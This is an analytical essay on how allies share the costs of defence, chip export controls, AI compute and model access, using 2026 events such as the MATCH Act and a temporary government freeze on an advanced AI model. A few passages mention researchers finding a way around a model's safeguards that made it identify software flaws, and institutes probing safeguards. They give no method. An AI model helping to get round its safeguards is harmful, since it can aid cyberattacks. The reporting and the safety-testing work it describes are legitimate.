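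By September the Pentagon had options for withdrawing 25,000 to 40,000 of its roughly 80,000 troops in Europe, according to an NBC report cited in Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026). In November The Straits Times reported that allies expected a cut of about 5,000. Its sources said this was because American officials were pleased with the increase in allied spending and had realised how much the war against Iran depended on forces in Europe. Congress had also restricted cuts below 76,000 troops, though Großwald notes that this limit applied only to funds for the fiscal year ending in September. Hegseth was due to send President Trump his final recommendations on 1 December.

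Under conditionality, the US promises a smaller troop cut to allies that spend more on defence. The Iran war weakened this threat because it made the private benefits that the US gets from its troops in Europe more obvious. The British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said that "the US is in Europe because it benefits the US". An ally that believes this will be less afraid of losing the troops.

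### Pressure, Russia or doubt?

European governments may be rearming because of American pressure, because they fear Russia, or because they doubt that the United States will defend them. These causes are hard to separate because American pressure works partly by creating that doubt, which matters only to a country that fears an attack.

Total spending doesn't show whether a country is responding to a greater threat or a greater chance of abandonment. The country in the abandonment example spends 2. If the Russian threat raises its security weight from 0.12 to 0.18, it spends 4.1. If the threat stays the same but the chance of abandonment rises from one in six to one in two, it spends 4.0. If both change, it spends 6.7.

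Location is a better clue, but it is still ambiguous. Four of the five countries that spend above 3.5% of GDP border Russia or Belarus, which suggests that the threat matters (Greece, the exception, has long armed against Turkey). But these four would also suffer the most if America abandoned its allies, so they should respond strongly to American pressure and to doubts about the American guarantee. Neutral countries such as Austria and Switzerland would be a useful comparison, because NATO's targets don't apply to them and they have no such guarantee to doubt. If they raised spending as much as allies at a similar distance from Russia, the threat would be the more likely explanation.

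The timing suggests more than one cause. European spending was already growing under President Biden, so fear of Russia was probably enough to start the increase. The 20% rise in 2025 came after Trump's return to office and may have more to do with pressure and doubt, though governments had ordered some of the equipment earlier. The American announcements of June 2026 came too late to explain most of this year's spending. Budgets for 2027 and 2028 will be a better test, especially if fear of Russia stays about the same while American policy changes.

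What governments buy may be the best evidence of why they are spending more. A country responding mainly to pressure has reason to stop at the target and to count whatever it can towards it, as the countries clustered at about 2% may be doing. A country that fears Russia but trusts the United States would favour forces that fight alongside American ones, such as infantry and artillery. One that doubts the United States would favour replacements for what the Americans might withhold, including refuelling aircraft, even where these cost more than relying on the American ones. The allies began working on how to fill those gaps within weeks of the June announcement, so doubt is already affecting their plans, though not yet much of their spending.

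## Sharing the cost of allied chip export controls

Allies can also contribute to their common defence by refusing to sell technology to a rival. The United States and several of its allies make the chips that train and run advanced AI models, and the machines that produce those chips. Since 2022 they have limited what their companies may sell to China, mainly to keep it from gaining a military advantage from AI. If the limits work, every ally is safer, including any that gave up no sales. The limits are therefore a public good, though allies pay for them mostly in lost business instead of taxes.

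### Substitutes and sole suppliers

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of the world's AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea supply most of the fast memory used in them. Chipmakers buy their machines mainly from five companies: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. A country that cannot buy the chips can try to make its own, so the controls cover the machines too.

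ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. It is the only maker of the most advanced kind, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Nikon and Canon in Japan compete with it in older machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). For other steps, such as laying down thin films and etching them away, Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam.

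When one supplier can replace another, export controls are a weakest-link good, meaning they are only as strict as the least strict supplier. If American companies stop selling etching machines to China but Tokyo Electron does not, Chinese factories can buy from Tokyo Electron. But the Netherlands can deny China EUV machines by itself because ASML is the only supplier, and ASML has never shipped one there.

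A factory needs every type of machine, so allies can hold it back by denying any one essential type. If dᵢₜ measures how strictly country i restricts machines of type t, from 0 to 1, the overall level of denial is

D = maxₜ (minᵢ dᵢₜ)

The formula rates each type of equipment by its least strict supplier, then takes the highest rating. Suppose the United States restricts etching machines at 0.9 and Japan at 0.3, while the Netherlands, as sole supplier, restricts lithography at 0.8. Denial is then 0.8, the rating for lithography. Further American restraint on etching adds nothing, and neither does Japanese restraint until it exceeds 0.8. The cheapest way to tighten the controls is to ask more of the Netherlands, so a small country can end up bearing much of the cost.

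Real factories can adapt more than the formula allows. Chinese chipmakers have produced fairly advanced chips without EUV by printing the same layer several times with DUV machines, which is slower and wastes more chips. American pressure has therefore moved to DUV machines.

### Restrictions since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of machines for making advanced chips. It also stopped Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories without a licence, which ended much of the servicing that American toolmakers did there. No ally had yet agreed to do the same. Japan's restrictions, on 23 kinds of equipment, took effect in July 2023, and Dutch restrictions on some DUV machines followed in September. American toolmakers had by then been under the stricter rules for more than nine months.

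In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over two older types of ASML machine that the Dutch rules had left out, on the grounds that they contained American parts. The Dutch government brought the same machines under its own licensing in September 2024, which gave the United States the restriction it wanted and returned control over ASML's licences to the Dutch. When the United States extended its rules to more foreign-made equipment that December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan.

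Servicing has become the other point of pressure. Lithography machines need spare parts and regular maintenance, so their maker can reduce the output of machines it sold years ago by no longer servicing them.

The early controls cost toolmakers less than one might expect, because Chinese demand surged for machines that the controls did not cover. As Chinese companies stocked up and built factories for older kinds of chips, China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 41% in 2024. China's share of American toolmakers' sales also rose, to more than a third in their 2024 financial years, so ASML's increase is not by itself evidence that an ally profited from American restraint.

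### Pax Silica

The United States has also built a wider supply-chain coalition called Pax Silica. The American think tank ITIF (2026) describes it as an initiative to reduce dependence on vulnerable suppliers of chips, minerals, energy and AI infrastructure. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington in June, during a week of lobbying against a bill to restrict ASML.

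In November ten partners went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes it as an agreement to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour. It created five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists Japan and South Korea among the signatories, but not the Netherlands.

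Signing commits a country to very little, which is probably one reason membership grew so fast. If a major supplier of chipmaking machines stays out, two dozen other members cannot make up for its absence. Broad membership is more useful against chip smuggling, because chips are small enough to pass through many countries. The weakest link may then be a trading hub that makes no chips. Two trading hubs, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, have signed.

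### The bill to make allies match

Sjoerdsma was lobbying against the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill that members of both American parties introduced in April 2026. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April.

The most detailed version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), drafted for that committee. It works in steps:

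| Days after the bill becomes law | What happens |
|---|---|
| 90 | American agencies identify "key chokepoint" machines and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips |
| 120 | They report to Congress on talks with allies, including any further incentives the allies need |
| 240 | They certify that every allied supplier has matching controls, or list those that do not |
| After that | The Commerce Department applies American controls to the listed countries' machines, parts and servicing |

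Press reports usually cite a 150-day deadline for allies, which the bill's Senate sponsors announced. The House version sets a deadline of 240 days, which the government can extend once by up to 60 days. The government can lift the American controls from a country that adopts its own, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the country has weakened its controls. The law would expire after five years.

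The agencies must consider whether China already makes comparable machines in large numbers when they decide what counts as a chokepoint. This fits the weakest-link rule, because a Chinese manufacturer is also a supplier, and it will never withhold its machines from China.

By July, congressional leaders planned to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad to pass without changes. Congress may therefore not consider it until next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

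### Who would lose the sales

The toolmakers each depend on China for a similar share of their revenue. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). IO+ gives a figure of about a fifth, which probably reflects more recent sales. The share was about a third at Applied Materials, Lam and KLA in their 2025 financial years, and about two-fifths at Tokyo Electron in the year to March 2025.

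Measured against national income, as burdens usually are, the differences are large:

| Country | Toolmakers | Annual sales to China | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Applied Materials, Lam, KLA | $19 billion | 0.06% |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron | $7 billion | 0.2% |
| Netherlands | ASML | up to $9 billion | 0.7% |

The American total comes from *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, an anonymous guide to the bill, and agrees with the companies' own sales figures. The Dutch figure is an estimate of the sales the bill would put at risk, taken from the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* by IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The American and Japanese figures cover all sales to China, including machines for older chips that the bill might not affect, so they overstate the losses.

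The lost income would also be smaller than the lost sales, because ASML keeps roughly half of its revenue after the direct costs of production. Losing $9 billion in sales would cost it closer to $5 billion, or about 0.4% of Dutch national income. The loss would be even smaller if chipmakers elsewhere, who are expanding quickly to meet demand for AI, bought some of the machines instead.

Even after these adjustments, the Dutch burden is by far the heaviest, and the Dutch security benefit is probably the smallest. Japan is China's neighbour, and American forces would do much of the fighting in a Pacific war. The Netherlands is far away and would benefit mainly because its most important ally would be stronger. Olson and Zeckhauser expected the larger allies to be overburdened, but here a small ally would be, because of what it happens to make.

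They would divide the cost according to benefits. If national income is a rough guide to benefits, the Netherlands should bear less than 4% of the three countries' losses, though it has about 26% of the sales at stake. Assuming that half of all lost sales is lost profit, the United States could correct the imbalance for both allies by paying about $5 billion a year, less than 1% of its defence budget. Members of Congress might still find it hard to defend payments to foreign toolmakers, and the companies would have an incentive to exaggerate their lost sales.

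### When one ally sells what the other withholds

A small example shows why compensation or a penalty might be necessary. Two allies make equivalent machines. If both sell to the rival, each earns 6 a year. If only one sells, it picks up most of the other's orders and earns 10. If both withhold, neither earns anything, but each gains security that it values at 8. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's:

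| | B withholds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **A sells** | 10, 0 | 6, 6 |

Both countries would be better off if both withheld than if both sold. But whatever the other does, each does better by selling (10 instead of 8 if the other withholds, 6 instead of 0 if the other sells), so both sell. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust cannot solve it, because a country that expects its partner to withhold still gains by selling and taking over the partner's orders. If a country that sold alone could not take over those orders and still earned only 6, it would be willing to withhold as long as it trusted its partner to do the same.

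Suppose A is the United States and values denial at 20. It would now withhold if B did. B would still sell, however, and the United States would then gain nothing from its restraint and go back to selling. A strong American interest in denial does not rescue the agreement unless the United States uses it to change B's choice. If the United States withholds, the possibilities are:

| Arrangement | B's payoff if it withholds | B's payoff if it sells | US payoff if B withholds |
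|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| US pays B 3 to withhold | 11 | 10 | 17 |
| US penalises B's sales by 3 | 8 | 7 | 20 |

Either arrangement makes withholding worthwhile for B, as long as B expects the United States to withhold too. If B expects American companies to keep selling, it will sell as well, unless the payment or penalty is larger than 6. The United States prefers the penalty and B prefers the payment, but B gets 8 even with the penalty, compared with 6 when both countries sell.

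That changes if B values denial at only 4. Withholding still raises the two countries' combined total from 12 to 24. A payment of 7 from the United States would leave B with 11 and the United States with 13, both more than they had when they sold. A penalty of 7 would also stop B's sales, but B would end up with 4, less than it had before any restrictions, and would have given up its sales for security that mostly benefits the United States.

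A sole supplier has no competitor whose restraint it can exploit or rely on. If B alone makes the machine and earns 10 from selling it, an American promise to withhold doesn't affect B's choice, because there is no American version. B will stop selling only if it values keeping the machine from the buyer at more than 10, or if someone pays or penalises it. This is roughly ASML's position in advanced lithography.

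### The argument between allies

The Dutch government says each country should set its own export rules, and its foreign ministry called American rules that apply abroad "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc reports. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from People's Daily Online, quotes the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the bill "extremely unwise" and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet with an interest in publicising the quarrel, but Dutch and European reports describe the same objections.

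These governments accept export controls in principle, and the Netherlands already has some. They object that Washington would decide how far the alliance needs to restrict exports, while other countries' companies would lose the sales. In the example's terms, they think the allied benefit is closer to 4 than to 8.

The Dutch also doubt that tighter controls would work. Members of the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it aims to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that losing access would push Chinese companies to develop their own machines faster.

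The strength of that objection depends on how much the controls speed up China's effort to build its own machines. Suppose China would need eight years if the allies kept selling, and an ally gains 8 units for each year of denial but gives up 6 units a year in sales. If controls don't change China's timeline, the ally gains 64 and gives up 48. If they shorten it to four years, the ally gains only 32 and still gives up 48, because it would otherwise have sold machines for all eight years. The ally breaks even if they shorten it to six years. According to the guide to the bill, analysts expect China to replicate DUV lithography by about 2030 at the earliest, but nobody knows how much a new law would add to that effort.

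The American argument is that allies profit from restraint they do not share. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which supports the bill of that name, says the bill would close an "allied gap" in the controls. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* explains the concern that China can get advanced tools from non-American suppliers, which puts American producers at a disadvantage. The House version of the bill directs officials not to read it as requiring controls that allies do not match in practice. The United States behaves the same way in the example, where it will not withhold if its ally sells.

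This charge of free riding fits Tokyo Electron better than ASML. Tokyo Electron can win etching orders that Applied Materials or Lam had to turn down, whereas ASML has no American rival in lithography, so its sales to China take nothing from an American company. ASML's sales can still make American restraint pointless if a Chinese factory combines its lithography machines with etching machines from a non-American supplier. The American toolmakers also have about $19 billion of sales to China, so they have hardly left the market to their competitors.

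The United States has a more believable threat over chip export controls than it has in NATO, where withdrawing troops also hurts the United States. Under the MATCH Act, if allies don't restrict sales, Washington restricts them itself, so carrying out the threat blocks the sales Washington wanted allies to block. The Dutch decision to require export licenses for the two older ASML models suggests that allies take such pressure seriously.

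The threat works only while allied machines contain American parts or technology. Each time Washington uses it, ASML and Tokyo Electron have more reason to design those parts out. Doing so would take years but could eventually leave the United States with only persuasion or payment. The House version calls for officials to identify what further incentives allies would need but does not specify who would pay for them.

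## Sharing compute and advanced AI models among allies

Countries that keep chips from China also have to decide how far to share them with one another. How much a member of an AI coalition can rely on its allies' compute and models, instead of paying for its own, depends on which ones it can use and whether their owners can withdraw access.

### What an ally can count as its own

A chip is a private good, because computing capacity used by one user is unavailable to others. Once an ally has bought and installed chips, they belong to it as much as an imported tank would. The seller can refuse to supply replacements but cannot easily shut down chips that are already running.

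A data centre on allied soil is harder to classify, because a foreign company often owns it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that the host government can tax the operator, inspect the site and require some data to stay in the country. The government does not automatically control the models that run there. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) found that Swiss companies have links to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those is located in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies have links to one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Hosting a company's headquarters or factory does not by itself give a government control.

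Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, come closest to a public good. As Lawfare notes, anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy, and copying leaves the original intact. An ally that held the weights could give them a pooling weight near 1, since nobody could recall them, although the model would fall behind without updates. Developers have good reason not to share their best weights, because each holder is another place from which a rival could steal them, which makes keeping them secret a weakest-link problem.

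Most allied users instead pay for access over the internet. The supplier runs the model on its own computers and can cut off one customer while still serving the rest, so access is a club good. Too many users can also strain the service. In March 2026 the American company Anthropic tightened its customers' usage limits at peak hours because it was short of compute.

Sharing AI models for cyber defence can benefit all allies or mainly one. In June 2026, about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries belonged to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives its most capable hacking models to defenders, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. If one of them finds a flaw in a common operating system, the repair protects everyone who installs it, whether or not they paid, and nobody can take it away later. But a search for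 flaws in one country's hospital networks mainly helps that country, which needs continued access to the model to repeat the search.

Nuclear deterrence is much harder to withhold from an ally than access to an AI model, because the United States would help its own enemy by abandoning an ally. A supplier that cuts off a model loses some fees and can restore the service the next day. A supplier that can exclude allies can also charge them, which removes much of the free riding that Olson and Zeckhauser described. But this arrangement leaves the ally dependent on the supplier and the supplier's government.

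### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Lawfare describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

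The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify software flaws. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If that finding is right, the order kept allies from using Fable 5 without keeping the reported ability from anyone else.

Most Americans lost access too, although Euronews (2026) reported that only users outside the United States had. For this reason, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejected the idea of a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. It thought the government probably used export control because no other legal tool was immediately available. The Pentagon and other American agencies were still using the company's most advanced models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top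 AI models* (2026).

American organisations also regained access first. On 26 June the government allowed some of them to use Mythos 5 again. The commerce secretary's letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, named the organisations and also covered their foreign employees. A Dutch engineer at one of these organisations could therefore use the model before the Dutch government could. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5, including for its partners abroad. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after nineteen days.

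AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) judged that the controls did little short-term damage. European users could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about as capable as Fable, and few governments had yet built American models deeply into their work. The loss of access mattered more for cyber defence. The EU had gained access to an earlier Mythos model about two months after the first American organisations. The policy researcher Helen Toner told the Irish Times that the export order had stopped allies from using the models just when they were supposed to be strengthening their defences.

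The value of guaranteed access to an American model depends on what an ally could use instead. Suppose the model is worth 100 a year to an ally, and the best substitute that nobody can withdraw is worth 80. A one-in-ten chance of losing the American model for a year is then an expected loss of 2, so the ally would pay little to avoid the risk. If the substitute were worth only 20, the expected loss would be 8. Allies therefore have more reason to build their own models if American ones pull further ahead, although catching up also becomes more expensive.

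The order made no exception for allies that had contributed their share. It applied to any foreign national anywhere, a reach that Just Security describes as unprecedented. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a supposedly voluntary framework for releasing models has become a licensing system in practice.

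Allies have less reason to pay if they may lose access anyway, as with the troop withdrawals that Blankenship studied. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands responded to the June order by calling for more control over what some now described as critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

### Who has the compute

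The United States has far more compute than all its allies together. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A much-quoted earlier estimate, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the American share at about three-quarters, but its data covered only 10–20% of world capacity. The two estimates used quite different methods, so their agreement is reassuring.

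Europe has roughly 5%, according to *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario. That leaves about 13% for everyone else, though the European figure measures electrical power and Epoch's measures computing. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no large AI data centre known to be operating when Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June. Since 2025, companies have announced far bigger sites, including 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, all of Europe will have about 2 gigawatts at the end of this year.

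On these figures, the largest member, the United States, carries a very disproportionate share. It has at least 80% of the compute outside China but, according to the American government, earns $30 trillion of the $65 trillion that it and its allies earn in a year. The gap between those two shares is much wider than the gap between its shares of NATO's income and military budgets in 1960.

### Profit and burden

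These shares can't be read as they would be for tanks, because companies build data centres to make money. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion this year, or 2% of national income, mostly on compute. That is about two-thirds of the share the United States spends on defence, but the companies expect to earn it back. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with current Nvidia chips takes in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, and is worth about $10 billion over its life.

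Allies that rent this compute are paying customers, and much of the profit goes to American shareholders, since Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. If the investment does badly and the owners have to sell cheaply, allied users will have received an unintended subsidy. Otherwise, an ally with little compute saves money but also loses business.

Economists define a country's burden as what it gives up beyond what it gets back. For a typical American site of 100 megawatts, state tax breaks are worth about $338 million over its life, or 3% of the site's value. Neighbours may also face higher electricity prices and pollution. These losses are real, but states mostly accept them to attract jobs and investment, which are private benefits.

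A coalition could impose a much clearer burden by asking a member to hold compute in reserve for its allies' defence. By keeping 100 megawatts idle, the owner would forgo up to $2.4 billion in the first year, minus any savings on electricity. No company would do that without payment. Free riding is therefore likely to appear in reserve capacity, security and testing, where the market pays little, long before it appears in the total number of data centres.

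### What national programmes give to partners

Most governments in the coalition want more compute at home, and their programmes yield joint products:

| Place | Plans and public support | Benefits kept at home | Benefits for partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Up to five public-private sites with about 100,000 chips each | Less reliance on foreign suppliers, research, local companies | Some spare capacity in a crisis |
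| Britain | Zones with cheaper electricity and faster grid connections | Investment, tax revenue | More sites for American developers, testing of their models |
| Japan | Subsidies for chips and domestic cloud companies | Japanese-language models, industry | Capacity near Asian users |
| South Korea | 4 gigawatts of announced projects | AI for its manufacturers | A second large Asian site |
| Gulf states | At least 8.5 gigawatts of announced projects | Income from selling compute, influence | Power and capital that American developers lack at home |

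The domestic benefits are large enough that these governments would probably go ahead without any alliance, as joint-product theory predicts. One benefit is control in an emergency, since a military that trains and runs its models at home need not worry that a foreign provider will cut it off.

Partners gain less than the number of new sites suggests, because the world's chip factories are already working close to capacity and chips sent to Germany are unavailable to Texas. Europe 2031 estimates that if Europe raised its share of world compute to 15% by 2031, the American share would be about nine percentage points lower and the total would hardly change. This is a little like Warr's result about transfers between allies.

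A new site adds to the coalition's compute if it can put chips to work sooner than other sites could. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 24 months to start running in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates, not counting delays from this year's war with Iran. Germany was the slowest of the ten countries they studied. The wait for a grid connection alone can reach seven years there and ten in the Netherlands, and it exceeds five around Tokyo. They estimate that a one-year delay costs an American site about $540 million, more than a doubling of its electricity price would. An ally that wants to help its partners might therefore do more by shortening these queues than by subsidising data centres.

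The EU's programme has moved more slowly than OpenAI's project in Abilene, Texas. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its planned computing sites, and the Abilene site received its first chips the same month. By December Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, as many as one of the European sites is supposed to have. A year later, construction had not begun on any of the European sites.

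The Gulf states are partners rather than treaty allies. A coalition that puts compute there gains electricity and capital but, as with a longer border, has more to defend. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Gulf governments also have close ties to China, which makes it riskier to store valuable model weights in their countries.

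Some of a host's gains are losses for its partners. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare compute with oil and suggest that even a single-digit share of world supply would give its host influence if the host could credibly take it offline. AI Frontiers similarly recommends that Europe host data centres, because an American company that depends on them has an interest in keeping Europe connected. Hosting would make Europe more secure against abandonment and leave the American government less free to restrict exports.

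### Rules for sharing

Governments and researchers have tried or proposed several ways to decide who gets chips and models:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who gets access | What happens to a member that does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip rule of January 2025 | Each buyer, at market prices | Close allies freely, most other countries up to a limit, rivals not at all | Nothing, since the tiers did not depend on contributions |
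| Investment pledges | Governments and companies that invest in the United States | Those whose pledges Washington accepts | It may not get export licences |
| Chips for Peace | Members, by regulating their own AI and sharing its benefits | Members and countries that would otherwise miss out | It can lose access to chips and cloud computing |
| Joint laboratory | Member governments, by an agreed formula | Members | The others can exclude it |
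| Middle-power coalition | Members, through joint purchases and investment | Members | The others can leave it out of the next project |
| Carnegie's compute coalition | Mostly private companies | Paying customers in partner countries | It attracts less investment |

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which let eighteen close allies and partners buy advanced chips almost without limit. Most other countries could buy about 50,000 each over three years, or twice that if they signed an agreement with the US government. Individual companies could qualify for more by meeting security standards. American companies with the broadest licences had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

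A country's place in the top tier had little to do with how much it contributed to the common defence. All five NATO members expected to meet the 3.5% target this year were in the second tier, while Ireland, which is not in NATO, was in the first. The rule was meant to keep chips from leaking to China, and a country can spend heavily on its army and still have weak export controls. But it gave governments on NATO's eastern flank a reason to think that their contributions to defence did nothing to improve their access to chips.

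In early 2025 the law firm Gibson Dunn wrote in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* that it expected much of the rule to survive the change of president, and it advised companies to plan accordingly. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Harvard Law Review notes that this also removed the category that would have put the most advanced model weights on the export control list. The government therefore had no ready-made rule for models when it acted against Anthropic a year later.

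Washington turned to individual bargains instead. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large as the ones it would build at home with American chips. Under this deal the country receiving the chips pays, but the money goes to the United States rather than to the coalition. A Polish or Japanese user gains nothing from a new data centre in Ohio unless the owner serves foreign customers. Such bargains may also give access to chips to the richest partners rather than to those whose safety matters most to the other allies. The same could happen with troops when allies pay to host them.

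The administration also has a programme to promote sales of American AI abroad. According to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), participating companies get faster licence reviews and priority for federal credit. The June order worked against this programme by making it riskier to rely on the United States. Someone in the technology industry told Axios that the order would make foreign customers less willing to commit to American AI.

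*Chips for Peace*, which the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024, comes closest to an alliance treaty. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The name recalls President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, which offered countries civilian nuclear technology under safeguards. The threat to withhold chips is credible if the main suppliers are members, because they have few rivals. But those suppliers would be the hardest members to punish, so the United States could break the rules at much less risk than a country like Portugal.

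A joint laboratory would give the smaller members AI models of their own. The usual model for such a laboratory is CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members pay roughly according to national income. CERN publishes its discoveries, so countries that pay nothing can still use them. An AI laboratory could share its model weights only with members, which would weaken the incentive to stay out. Meta will invest $125 billion this year and still trails the leading AI developers. If they all paid, America's allies could match that investment with about 0.4% of their combined income, though they would still need American chips.

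AI Frontiers suggests the Eurofighter as a model for middle powers such as France, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain jointly developed the aircraft and divided the factory work in proportion to the number each planned to buy. Britain ordered 232 of the first 620, or 37%, and got 37% of the production work. This work was a private benefit that a country could get only by paying, which discouraged free riding. But the arrangement also obliged the partners to spread production over four countries, whether or not that was efficient. A compute project could divide processing time by contribution and let members build data centers wherever power is available soonest.

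Phillips-Robins and colleagues would rely more on the market. They propose a loose network, led by the United States, whose members would speed up one another's investment, set common rules for companies and recognise one another's safety tests. This arrangement is the easiest to join because it requires little public money, but for the same reason it does not guarantee allies access when compute is scarce.

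All these arrangements focus on what members owe, but after June 2026 allies may care more about what the supplier owes them. The United States could promise three months' notice before restricting a model that allies use for defence, or let a trusted ally store a copy of the weights that it could run only if access ended. A stored copy would raise the ally's pooling weight, but thieves would have one more target, and the United States would lose some of the leverage that makes members contribute.

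### Testing models for everyone

An allied government has to know what a model can do if it wants to rely on the model safely or dispute an American decision about it. Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Their findings can be a public good. If a British institute discovers a way around a model's safeguards and the developer fixes it, users in Japan are safer too.

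Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and catching it is worth 10 to each of three allies. A test costs 4 and has a 50% chance of finding it. The first test is worth 5 to each ally, so one of them will pay for it alone. A second, independent test would raise the chance of detection from 50% to 75%. That is worth 2.5 to each ally and 7.5 to all three together, but no ally will spend 4 to gain 2.5, so the allies will run one test when they should run two. A third test would add only 3.75 in total, less than it costs.

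Here too, private benefits can give an ally enough reason to pay for its own test. If the second ally also learned something worth 2 about its own hospitals or language, the test would be worth 4.5 to that ally, and it would pay for it. Such benefits may be a better reason for a country to have its own institute than the good of the coalition.

According to AI Frontiers, testing capacity is concentrated in Britain and is one of the things that make middle powers useful to American developers. Early budgets fit that description and suggest that the smaller ally carried the heavier burden, as with Dutch lithography. Britain gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023, while Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's, but it provided more than ten times as much money, although its funding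 covered more than one year.

Budgets leave out the considerable testing that developers do themselves and the help they give the government. In June Anthropic promised the American government early access to its most capable models, staff to work with official testers and a "significant compute allocation". The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them and agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

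Other allies may be unable to contribute even if they are willing to pay, because their institutes can test only the models they can access. Anthropic made its promises to the American government. An ally that gets a model two months late can look for flaws that others missed, but it will have had no say in whether the model was safe to release. If allies recognised one another's tests, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose, companies would not have to repeat the same work in every country. But governments would also be tempted to leave the work to the best-funded institute, unless recognition depended on each member running some tests of its own and sharing the results.

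## How rivals respond to an allied AI coalition

When allies share chips and models, they also change their rivals' incentives. China can respond to an AI coalition by building more chips and models of its own, withholding materials the allies need, copying their models or sabotaging them. If China responds strongly enough, the allies may spend more without becoming safer, as Bruce and Ihori found for military blocs.

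### The entente proposal

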